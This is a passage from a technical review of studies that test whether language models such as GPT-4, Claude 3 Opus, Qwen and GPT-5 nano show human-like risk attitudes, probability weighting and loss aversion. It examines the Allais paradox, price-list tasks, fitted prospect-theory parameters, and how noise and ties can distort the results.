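Other explanations also fit, including a wrong belief about the 80% chance. The complexity-averse agent from the previous section, with linear utility and a k of 0.5, would show the human pattern. It values the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,800, so it takes the sure 3,000. It values the 20% chance of 4,000 at 400 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 375, so it takes the 20% chance. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the pattern can satisfy independence if utility also depends on what the agent would have received from the option it turned down. For example, someone who would strongly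 regret missing a sure 3,000 has an extra reason to choose it, but that reason disappears when both options are long shots.

A consistent pair of answers does not rule out probability weighting either. The agent that squares each chance takes the 3,000 in both choices, because squaring lowers the ratio of the two chances of winning from 0.8 to 0.64 each time.

### Early tests on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

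Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz were among the first to treat a language model as a participant in a psychology experiment. In their 2022 preprint, *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 story problems and gambles from human studies. The model made reasonable choices between gambles, but small changes to the story problems could make its answers much worse.

*Risk aversion and GPT-3*, a short forum post that built on their work, offered GPT-3 a choice between an even chance of a prize and a sure amount. GPT-3 chose the sure amount even when it was 80% below the gamble's expected value, which is like taking $10 over an even chance of $100. In the power form, this would require a σ below about 0.30. But the test used only one kind of choice, so it can't distinguish strong risk aversion from a habit of picking whatever is certain.

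In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, on the Allais paradox. The model violated independence in the opposite direction from people. In the pairs above, the opposite pattern is to gamble when a sure amount is available and then take the safer of the two long shots. This pattern cannot be explained by a certainty effect, which makes a sure amount more attractive.

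Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested consistency over a larger number of decisions. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as a human decision maker and had it divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. In the risk version, the goods were two assets with equal chances of being the one that paid. The other versions paired money now with money in a month, money for oneself with money for someone else, and meat with tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each set of 25 decisions 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people in the United States.

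They scored the answers by checking whether any utility function could explain them. For example, suppose a unit of asset A costs 1 point and a unit of asset B costs 2, and the model spends 100 points on 20 units of A and 40 of B. When the prices swap, it spends 100 points on 40 of A and 20 of B. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for 80 points, so its choices contradict each other. The score, called the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest share of the budget at which no contradiction remains. It is 0.8 in this example and 1 for consistent choices.

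GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than the human subjects in all four versions, and changing the temperature made little difference. Its score fell significantly when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and when they asked it to pick from 11 ready-made combinations.

A high score means that some utility function over the two amounts fits the choices, but that function need not follow expected utility theory. The chance-squaring agent, for example, would score a perfect 1. The test also could not detect a certainty effect, because both assets always had the same chance of paying.

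### Classic questions for twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Most of the questions came from classic psychology experiments. The models were a large one, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered each question 100 times at temperature 0.5.

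The researchers called an answer rational if it followed expected utility theory and the laws of probability. They called it human-like if it was irrational but matched the most common human answer, and "other" if it was neither. The four large models answered the three questions about prospect theory as follows:

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
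| Even chance of $1,000 or a sure $500, as gains and as losses | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% human-like | 100% rational |
| Accept or refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | 100% rational | 66% human-like, 34% rational | 88% human-like, 12% rational | 100% rational |
| 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, as gains and as losses | 92% rational, 8% other | 100% other | 100% other | 28% rational, 72% other |

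The last question tests whether small chances get too much weight. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, 72% of people preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds to a sure 5 pounds, and 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 pounds to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. None of the four large models ever gave this pair of answers.

Bini and colleagues explain their categories with the first question, where the rational answer is the sure option in both versions. If the same standard applies to the 0.1% question, every "other" answer means the model accepted a small risk of losing $5,000 to avoid a sure loss of $5, which is the opposite of what overweighting a small chance of loss predicts. In the gain version, the model could have chosen either option. Gambling both times suggests risk seeking, or a habit of choosing option A, since the prompts always list the gamble first. Taking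 the sure gain and gambling on the loss would fit prospect theory's value function without any overweighting of small chances.

This question is also a weaker test than an Allais pair, because a utility function that is concave below the agent's current wealth and convex above it would produce the human answers without any probability weighting.

The $1,000 question keeps final wealth the same across a gain version and a loss version. In the gain version, the prompt gives the model $1,000 and then offers an even chance of another $1,000 or a sure $500. In the loss version, it gives the model $2,000 and then offers an even chance of losing $1,000 or a sure loss of $500. In both versions, the model would end up with $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure amount in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version every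 time.

The prompt format may have influenced these answers. Both versions appeared in one prompt, so a model's first answer could have affected its second despite an instruction to treat them as separate. The answer template also put the choice before the explanation, so the explanation could not have guided the choice.

The models did much better on questions about beliefs. For example, all four correctly said in every run that a fair coin's chance of landing tails is unchanged after it lands heads. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. The corresponding counts were eight and three for GPT-4, eight and four for Claude 3 Opus, and five and three for Llama 3 70B.

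This contrast was larger in newer models. The large newer models gave human-like answers to preference questions about 27 percentage points more often than the older ones did, and rational answers to belief questions about 41 points more often. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power may have improved beliefs, but they did not test this. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and later models tend to choose by expected value more often.

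The belief results make it less likely that the models' human-like choices came from a general inability to reason about chance. But the belief questions were about other situations, so the results do not show which probability a model used when choosing between gambles.

### Gains and losses in different stories

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether the setting changes how models respond to gains and losses. Each scenario offered a sure 0.5 points, an even chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points, so all three options had an expected value of 0.5. The points were an advantage to win in the gain version and a loss to prevent in the loss version. GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking answered each version 25 times.

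Prospect theory predicts fewer safe choices in the loss version. The table gives the share of safe choices for all the models together:

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route dispute | 82.1% | 88.0% |
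| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The prediction holds for the championship game and the military scenarios, fails for the merger and the trade dispute, and is reversed for the career change. According to the abstract, military scenarios produced far larger effects than civilian ones, but the largest effect by far came from the championship game. The story affected models with extended reasoning at least as much as the others.

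The gain and loss versions of the stories differ in more than how they describe the outcome. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left, so a sure half-point lead is very useful. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, and preventing the loss of another half point would not help it win. GPT-4o gave this reason for choosing the riskiest option. A coach who cares only about winning would play safe in the tied game whatever their attitude to risk, and would have little to lose by gambling in the other.

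The military scenarios raise a similar problem. OpenAI's o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its military decisions, so it usually understood the stated chances. In one answer, it noted that all three options were worth 0.5 points, then compared casualties, allies' reactions and the risk of a wider war. If the model counts those consequences, the options no longer have equal value, and its choice doesn't measure how it weights probabilities.

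Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a version in mathematical notation with no story. Both models always said they were indifferent between the options, for both gains and losses. When Payne required them to choose, there was still no framing effect. However, o3 treated the value function as linear in its reasoning, and indifference follows from that by arithmetic. If the problem specified a linear function, these answers show that o3 can calculate an expected value, but they don't reveal its own attitude to risk.

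### Remembered answers

Bini and colleagues reused well-known questions with few changes, so the models may have learned the published answers in training. This could also explain the difference between preferences and beliefs, because a textbook gives the correct answer to a belief question but reports what most people chose for a preference question. But recall can't be the full explanation, because the 0.1% question comes from the same 1979 paper as the $1,000 question, and none of the large models gave the human answers to it.

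Describing human behavior in the prompt can also change the answers. Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with a prompt that only told the model to act as a rational investor, this prompt reduced rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions by 29 percentage points and increased human-like ones by 20.

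Researchers can reduce the risk of recall by changing the numbers, but changing only the payoffs may not be enough. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) restates Allais's first choice with prizes of $1 billion and $2 billion but keeps the familiar chances of 89%, 10% and 1%, so a model could still recognize the problem. The algebra works for other chances too. For example, a researcher could offer a sure $2,700 against a 70% chance of $4,300, and then a 30% chance of $2,700 against a 21% chance of $4,300.

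Payne wrote new scenarios so that a model could not recall a particular question, but it may still recognize the type of experiment. For example, o3 referred to the "prospect-theory" value function in one of the mathematical problems.

### Ties

In Payne's scenarios and in both of Bini and colleagues' gain-and-loss questions, all the options have the same expected value. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them, so it can give any combination of answers without violating expected utility theory. Even the switch that three models made in every run on the $1,000 question violates the theory only if they actually preferred the options they chose.

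When a model values two gambles equally, a small habit can decide its answer every time. At temperature 0.5, a logit difference of 3 between two answers is enough to produce the same answer in more than 99% of runs. This rate measures how reliably the model chooses a gamble, but not how much money it would give up to get that gamble.

A researcher can measure how risk-averse a model is by raising the gamble's prize slightly. If a model takes a sure $500 over a 50% chance of $1,000 but switches when the prize rises to $1,020, its risk premium is at most about 2% of the expected value. In each Allais pair, the two options already differ in expected value. A risk-neutral agent takes the riskier option in both choices, and an agent that takes the sure $500,000 gives up $195,000 of expected value.

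### Noise in common-ratio tests

Noise can make an agent that follows expected utility theory appear to show a common-ratio effect. Suppose a model's choice probabilities are a logistic function of the difference in expected utility, and in 80% of runs it takes a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so the model takes a 25% chance of $3,000 over a 20% chance of $4,000 in only 59% of runs. If a researcher pairs the runs at random, 33% of the pairs show the typical human pattern, which is to choose the sure $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000, and 12% show the reverse.

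Noise can also hide a real effect. If the model chooses a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000 in only 20% of runs, the same logistic rule predicts that it will choose the 25% chance of $3,000 in 41% of runs. A certainty effect that raised the first rate to 41% would make the two rates equal, so the test would not detect it. Common-consequence pairs don't have this problem under the logistic rule, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices.

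Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should compare valuations. Researchers would ask what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and then what prize at a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility theory, both answers should be the same. An agent with square-root utility, for example, would answer $2,560 both times. Prospect theory with the median human parameters predicts about $2,270 and $3,530. The gap between the two answers shows the size of the effect as well as its direction. McGranaghan and colleagues found little evidence of a common-ratio effect on average and large differences between individuals.

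Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that noise can bias valuations too. Suppose the square-root agent makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 units of utility. In the second valuation, the chances are divided by four, so the same error counts four times as much. Because the utility function is curved, the errors raise the average answers to $2,585 and $2,960, which looks like a common-ratio effect. The median answer is still $2,560 in both cases.

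They also question the assumption that noise is added separately to the value of each lottery. If an agent's utility function varies at random from one choice to the next, expected utility theory predicts equal choice rates in both parts of a common-ratio pair, so comparing the rates is a fair test. A language model could have either kind of noise. Sampling an answer letter from fixed logits resembles adding noise to each lottery's value, while writing out different reasons on each run may be closer to having a utility function that varies.

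Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test that works for both. It counts a common-ratio effect only if the agent takes the sure amount more than half the time in the first choice and the larger prize more than half the time in the second. The noisy model with rates of 80% and 59% does not count as showing the effect, because it prefers the $3,000 option both times. The test still needs enough runs, since with 50 runs per prompt, a model with a true rate of 59% will have an observed rate below half about 8% of the time by chance.

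The stricter test gives weaker but considerable support for the effect in people. An earlier survey found evidence consistent with the effect in 78% of 143 experiments. Under the stricter test, 41% show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, each pattern appears 10% of the time, partly because they used a wider range of prizes and chances than earlier studies. Even prospect theory predicts no preference reversal for many of these combinations, so a single pair of lotteries is a poor test of whether a language model has a certainty effect.

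A researcher could instead give the model two price lists. One would compare different sure amounts with an 80% chance of $4,000, and the other would compare 25% chances of those amounts with a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility theory with logistic noise, the model would pick each option half the time at the same amount in both lists, however noisy its choices are. The researcher would have to put each option first equally often, because a fixed preference for one position shifts this 50% point further in the list with the smaller chances.

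## Utility and weighting curves fitted to model choices

Two choices can show that no utility function explains an agent's answers, but measuring how sharply the agent's utility and weighting curves bend takes more. Researchers collect dozens of choices and search for the values of σ, γ and λ that best reproduce them. In these estimates, some language models seem to give small chances too much weight, some too little, and some the weight stated in the prompt.

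The studies use different letters for these quantities. Below, σ is always the exponent on money, and a γ somewhat below 1 means that small chances get too much weight.

### Price lists with one answer each

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, gave three commercial models a version of the Tanaka questionnaire. It has two lists of 14 choices about gains and one list of seven choices that include losses:

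| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 30% chance of $20, otherwise $5 | 10% chance of a prize that rises from $34 to $850, otherwise $2 |
| List 2 | 90% chance of $20, otherwise $15 | 70% chance of a prize that rises from $27 to $65, otherwise $2 |
| List 3 | Even chance of a small win or a small loss | Even chance of winning $15 or losing $5 to $10 |

For each list, the model gave one number, the last row in which it preferred option A. The prompt included an instruction not to explain. Jia and colleagues ran the questionnaire 300 times per model. For each run, they found the range of σ and γ that fitted the first two answers and took the midpoint, then used the third answer to estimate λ.

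They used a weighting function that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). At the values they found for the three models, it gives weights within 0.02 of the Tversky–Kahneman formula at chances of 10% and 90%, so the two kinds of γ are roughly comparable here. The averages were:

| | σ | γ | λ | Weight of a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 | 0.069 |
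| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 | 0.152 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 0.125 |
| Human comparison sample | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 | 0.169 |

All three models look risk averse, and two of them overweight small chances as people do. GPT-4 Turbo does the reverse.

An agent with GPT-4 Turbo's average σ and γ would choose option A in every row of the first list, even the last, where option B offers a 10% chance of $850. In that row it would give up about $77 in expected value by choosing a lottery with an expected value of $9.50. The averages combine many runs and need not describe any single run, but they suggest that the model often gave a very high row number.

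Claude 3 Opus's estimates are close to what a default answer would produce. The prompt allowed row numbers from 1 to 13, so the middle answer is 7. A σ of 0.65 and a γ of 0.70 fit an agent that answers 7 to each of the first two lists, and an agent with Claude 3 Opus's average estimates would answer 7 and 6. On the first list, 7 is also the risk-neutral answer, because the two options have equal expected values when the large prize is $77. On the second list, the expected values are already equal in the first row, so the risk-neutral answer is 1 and a 7 looks like strong caution. A model that ignored the lotteries and named the middle row would therefore appear to have human-like risk aversion and probability weighting. One number per list can't show whether Claude 3 Opus did this. The published figures for this model also contain a mistake. Its γ ranged from 0.555 to 0.81 across runs, which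 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.13, but Jia and colleagues report 0.26.

The direction of the weighting also changed when the prompt described a person. Jia and colleagues asked each model to consider the risk preferences of someone with a randomly chosen age, sex, education, marital status and place of residence. γ crossed 1 in both GPT-4 Turbo, where it fell from 1.18 to 0.85, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, where it rose from 0.88 to 1.22. σ rose from 0.40 to 0.74 for GPT-4 Turbo and fell from 0.50 to 0.25 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. These changes are not a contradiction, because the new prompt asks about someone else's preferences, but they mean that the first set of values can't be used to predict how these models will choose on a user's behalf.

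### Certainty equivalents from 56 lotteries

*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) followed Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment more closely. Each prompt described one lottery and seven sure amounts, and the model accepted or rejected each amount and then gave a reason. The point where it switched between accepting and rejecting gave the lottery's certainty equivalent. Ross and colleagues asked about each of 56 lotteries 100 times at temperature 1, then fitted the Tversky–Kahneman formulas to the certainty equivalents by nonlinear regression.

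The study began with nine models but fitted curves to only two. To be included, a model had to be consistent within more than 80% of its answers, meaning that it never rejected one sure amount and accepted a worse one in the same answer. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which also appears in the table above, failed. Asking for a single row number hides this kind of inconsistency, because a single number cannot be inconsistent.

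For gains, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both had a γ of about 1 and were less risk averse than people. For losses, GPT-4 avoided risk, which corresponds to a σ above 1, while GPT-4 Turbo sought risk, as people do. GPT-4 Turbo also distorted the chances of losses more than people do, giving too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones.

The sample prompt states the lottery's expected value, which makes the gain result less surprising. A model can get a γ of 1 by comparing each sure amount with that figure, without using the probability. Stating the expected value doesn't guarantee this result, though, since the sample prompt is about losses and GPT-4 Turbo departed from expected value on losses.

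Noise could explain part of the distortion for losses. In the sample prompt, the lottery is a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, so the expected loss is $95. The seven sure losses run from $50 to $100, but most are near the low end and the middle one is about $62. If a model with a linear value function switches at the middle by mistake, the fit will give the $100 loss a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.90. If the same list were paired with a 10% chance of losing $100, the same mistake would give a weight of 0.24 instead of 0.10. Together, the two errors would look like an extreme case of the human pattern. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was less reliable with losses than GPT-4 and sometimes made riskier choices than its own stated strategy implied. The fitted formulas also explained less of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's certainty equivalents, 92% against 99%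 for GPT-4.

Ross and colleagues then tried to change GPT-4's risk attitude. Telling it to be risk averse, or not to be, had little reliable effect, but showing it one example of a risk-averse or loss-averse set of answers moved its choices in the intended direction. This result is at least as consistent with GPT-4 copying a strategy for filling in the list as with it having a fixed attitude to risk.

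In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) gave a similar task to Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba. They report 56 lotteries with stakes from 20 to 200, but the design they describe has nine lotteries for each of seven stakes, which would make 63. They repeated each lottery 100 times at temperature 1 and fitted the same formulas by least squares. Both payoffs in their gain lotteries were above zero, which helps to separate σ from γ.

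| | σ | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 1.06 | 1.00 | |
| Losses | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.54 |

An agent with Qwen's fitted values for gains would price a 50% chance of winning $100 at about $52, slightly above its expected value of $50. With the fitted values for losses, the agent would give a 10% chance of losing $100 a weight of 0.144 and pay up to about $12.50 to avoid it. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values for people, it would pay up to about $13.40. So Qwen's fitted values give prices close to expected value for gains and close to the human figure for this kind of loss.

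The loss estimates were fragile. When Corazzini and colleagues told the model that it was a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, the gain values barely moved, but λ dropped from 1.54 to 0.80, so losses seemed to matter less than equal gains. Both names produced the same loss estimates (σ = 0.600, γ = 0.700 and λ = 0.800), and the formula explained only 61% of the variation. A fitting program often returns round numbers like these when it stops at its starting values or at a limit, so the drop in λ may come more from the program than from the names.

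### Bets on a hidden coin

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite distortion with a different kind of task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They used the Cambridge Gambling Task, which psychologists developed to study risk-taking in patients. The player sees ten boxes of two colors, and one of them hides a coin. The player picks a color and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of their points on it. If six boxes are red, for example, a bet on red has a 60% chance of winning. The game has 64 rounds, and the split between colors ranges from 6:4 to 9:1.

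Five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) and 120 people played the game. The models wrote down their reasons before each choice and saw the results of earlier rounds. All five picked the majority color almost every time, even at 6:4, where people often did not. The models' bets differed much more. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points whatever the split, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet over 60%, GPT-4o generally bet less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%. People made small bets at 6:4 and much larger ones as the odds improved.

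Li and colleagues fitted a formula that contains neither λ nor an adjustable σ. It fixes utility as a logarithm and has a separate parameter for risk aversion. For the chances it uses

P(red) = c × r^γ / (c × r^γ + (1 − c) × (1 − r)^γ),

where r is the share of red boxes and c is a bias toward red. The paper writes γ as α. With no bias, c is 0.5, and a γ above 1 pushes chances away from 50%, so a 90% chance counts for more than 90% and a 10% chance for less than 10%. All five models had a significantly higher γ than the human players. Li and colleagues conclude that the models see likely events as even more likely than they are, and unlikely events as even less likely.

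Another reason for a high γ is that the formula uses P(red) both as the chance of winning that the player uses to value a bet and as the probability that the player picks red. At 6:4, an unbiased player with a γ of 1 would pick the majority color in only 60% of rounds. A player who picks it in 99% of rounds needs a γ of about 11, which under the formula means that the player treats a 60% chance as 99%. But a player who knows that the chance is exactly 60% should also pick the majority color every time, since it wins more often, so choosing correctly is enough to raise γ in this task.

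The bets support this explanation. All five models picked the majority color, but that was all they had in common, and their bets ranged from under 30% to about 90% of their points. If they had treated the majority color as almost certain to win, we would expect all of them to bet heavily. This isn't proof, because the risk-aversion parameter can account for small bets. Fitting γ to the bets alone, without the choice of color, would better test how the models treat the chances.

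### Even chances and ties

The most recent study in this group, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026), tested newer models but used only gambles with a 50% chance. The direction of weighting can't be determined from its results, because the weight at one probability doesn't show how the curve bends elsewhere. The model it calls prospect theory therefore has σ and λ but no γ.

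Nine models chose between a gamble and a sure option, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. A third of the choices involved only gains and a third only losses. In the rest, the gamble could win or lose money and the sure option was £0. Each model made 90 choices in each of 30 runs, with a separate prompt for each choice. The researchers then compared several formulas by their Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

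Some version of prospect theory had the best score for eight of the nine models, but most choices followed expected value. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano chose the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of trials when its expected value was higher, and in 0.2% to 10.0% when it was lower. Across all nine models, the loss-aversion parameter λ was between 0.88 and 1.59, mostly far below the human median of 2.25.

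When the two options had the same expected value, every model except GPT-4o mini preferred the sure one, taking the gamble in 10.8% to 38.1% of trials. Strong risk aversion doesn't fit the other trials, although this result looks like clear risk aversion on its own. An agent with a σ of 0.5 values an even chance of £10 at £2.50, so it would take a sure £3 or £4 over the gamble, even though the gamble's expected value is £5. In about half of the trials with only gains or only losses, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. This agent would take the sure amount in all the close trials with only gains, including those in which the gamble had the higher expected value.

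A very slight utility curve fits much better. An agent with a σ of 0.96 and a choice sensitivity of 10 would take an even chance of £10 over a sure £5 in 22% of runs, but over a sure £4 in more than 99.9%. It would value the gamble at £4.86, a risk premium of only 14 pence.

Even this slight curve probably misdescribes GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Its BIC was 879 with expected value alone and slightly worse, at 886, with a single σ added for both gains and losses. Allowing separate values of σ for gains and losses, together with λ, lowered it to 736. A simple habit of taking the sure option in a tie would produce this pattern. A single σ can't describe that habit, because a σ below 1 favors the sure option among gains but the gamble among losses. Describing it takes a σ slightly below 1 for gains and another slightly above 1 for losses. In the two models the researchers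 studied most closely, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the two values differed by at most 0.08, and where the difference was statistically significant, σ was lower for gains.

The effect of ties is easy to check in a second task, where the model decided whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. GPT-5 nano made 1,350 of these choices with no earlier answers in view. Expected value predicted 86.4% of them correctly and missed about 184. A predicted 50% was scored as a prediction to buy, so each tie in which the model declined counted as a miss. Error was measured by log-likelihood, which reflects how well a formula predicts the choices, and each 50% prediction adds ln 2, or 0.693, to it. For 184 misses that comes to 127.5, out of a total error of 127.7 for expected value, so almost all of the error came from ties that the model turned down.

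Prospect theory predicted every choice correctly in this task and lowered the BIC from 263 to 44. This required very little loss aversion, because a loss aversion parameter (λ) slightly above 1 is enough to make an equal chance of gaining or losing the same percentage worse than not buying. The researchers didn't interpret λ here, since its size is hard to estimate from almost perfectly predictable choices. The better fit is compatible with a language model that follows expected value and doesn't buy when the expected values are equal.

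This explanation doesn't apply equally to all the models. For the other four that followed expected value closely, adding one σ lowered the BIC by between 263 and 703 points in the main task, so their utility for money is probably curved to some degree. GPT-4o mini took the gamble in 53.6% of the trials where it was the worse option. Llama 4 Maverick took it in 31.9% of trials where it was better and 22.8% where it was worse, and no formula fitted this model's choices well.

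The study also asked the models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. When GPT-5 nano rated each amount in a separate prompt, its ratings for gains followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.16. If that were its σ, it would value an even chance of £10 at about 13 pence, which is very different from what its choices implied. When it rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponent rose to 0.98. The strong curvature therefore depended on rating each amount alone, whereas a choice always presents at least two options together. This makes a model's ratings of how outcomes would feel a poor substitute for a utility function fitted to its choices.

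### Why the directions differ

The table compares the weight that each study found for small chances:

| Study | Models | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Too little | Not measured separately |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro | Too much | Not measured separately |
| Ross and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | As stated | Too much, and more so than people |
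| Corazzini and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 32B | As stated | Too much, but less so than people |
| Li and colleagues | Five models | Too little (each bet could win or lose) | Too little (each bet could win or lose) |
| *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* | Nine models | Not measured | Not measured |

Two studies of GPT-4 Turbo found different results for gains. In one, the model was more risk averse than people and underweighted small chances. In the other, it was less risk averse than people and took the chances as stated. The two teams may have used different releases of the model, but their tasks also differed. Ross and colleagues had the model judge each sure amount, and their sample prompt gave the expected value. Jia and colleagues had it compare two lotteries across 14 rows and report the result as one number, without writing out any reasoning. This task requires far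 more unaided calculation, so the γ fitted to its answers is more likely to reflect failed arithmetic or a default answer.

The result from Li and colleagues probably reflects the formula more than the models, since their γ rises whenever a player reliably picks the likelier color. It shouldn't count as contradicting the studies that used certainty equivalents.

The difference between gains and losses is harder to explain in this way, because it appears within the same task in two studies. It may be a real difference in attitude. It may also reflect confusion, since accepting or rejecting a sure loss is a more confusing question than accepting or rejecting a sure gain, and both studies found noisier answers for losses. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could give the model each sure loss in its own prompt and center the amounts on the lottery's expected value, so that confused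 answers would no longer look like overweighting.

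## Whether prospect theory fits, and whether its parameters are pinned down

A fitting program returns a σ and a γ for almost any set of choices, even choices unrelated to the lotteries. Before interpreting these values, a researcher needs to check whether the formula predicts the choices well and whether very different values would predict them just as well. The second check is needed because a formula can predict almost perfectly and still leave its parameters undetermined.

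### Seven models on the full questionnaire

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, checked how well prospect theory fitted seven models, using the whole Tanaka questionnaire, including the third list, in which every lottery can win or lose money. Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen designed the lists for villagers in Vietnam in *Risk and Time Preferences* (2010), so that the first two lists together determine σ and the weighting parameter. For example, someone who switches at the seventh row of the first list could have 0.4 for both parameters, 0.7 for both, or 1 for both. Switching at the seventh row of the second list fits a σ of 0.8 with a weighting parameter of 0.6, 0.7 with 0.7, or 0.6 with 0.8, so only 0.7 for both parameters fits both answers.

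The villagers named one switching row per list, whereas Wang and colleagues asked the models about each row separately, 256 times and in random order, so a model did not have to switch anywhere. They told the five open models to answer without reasoning, and let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but forbade them to calculate expected values.

Wang and colleagues judged each fit by two measures. One was mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the predicted and actual share of runs in which the model chose option K, the safer one. If the formula predicts 70% for a row and the model chose K in 80% of runs, the error for that row is 0.10. They considered a fit unreliable if its MAE was above 0.20.

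The other measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², compares the formula with a coin flip. For every choice, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the option the model chose. The sum of these logarithms is the log-likelihood, and

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the formula) / (log-likelihood of a coin flip).

A score of 0 means the formula predicts choices no better than a coin flip, and a score of 1 means it predicts every choice with certainty. Wang and colleagues required a score of at least 0.10.

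| Model | σ | γ | λ | MAE | R² | Meets both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.753 | 0.010 | 0.332 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.155 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.503 | 0.896 | 1.909 | 0.257 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | 1.213 | 0.161 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 4.000 | 0.115 | 0.206 | Yes |
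| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 1.499 | 0.134 | 0.225 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect theory doesn't describe all the models and that it fits larger ones better. Their evidence for the effect of size is mixed. Among the three Qwen models, the middle one fails both criteria and the smallest has the lowest error in the table. They recommend using models with at least 14 billion parameters in systems built on prospect theory, although the 14-billion-parameter model they tested failed.

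Even the best R² in the table, 0.225, is low. It means that the formula gave the chosen options a typical probability of about 58%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The score is low partly because noisy choices limit it. If a model chooses K in 70% of runs and the formula predicts exactly 70%, the MAE is zero but R² is only 0.12. This fit would pass both criteria even if the model chose K in 70% of runs regardless of the lotteries. A stricter test would compare the formula with the model's overall rate of choosing K instead of with a coin flip.

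Qwen2.5-7B comes close to this case on the first list. With a γ of 3.645, a 10% chance gets a weight of only 0.00025, so the large prize in option U hardly counts. The fitted formula predicts that the model chooses K in 67% of runs in every row, whether the prize is $68 or $1,700. In the last row, the expected value is $19 for option K and $174.50 for option U. GPT-5-Mini's fitted values also give a nearly constant predicted rate of choosing K on this list, between 69% and 70%.

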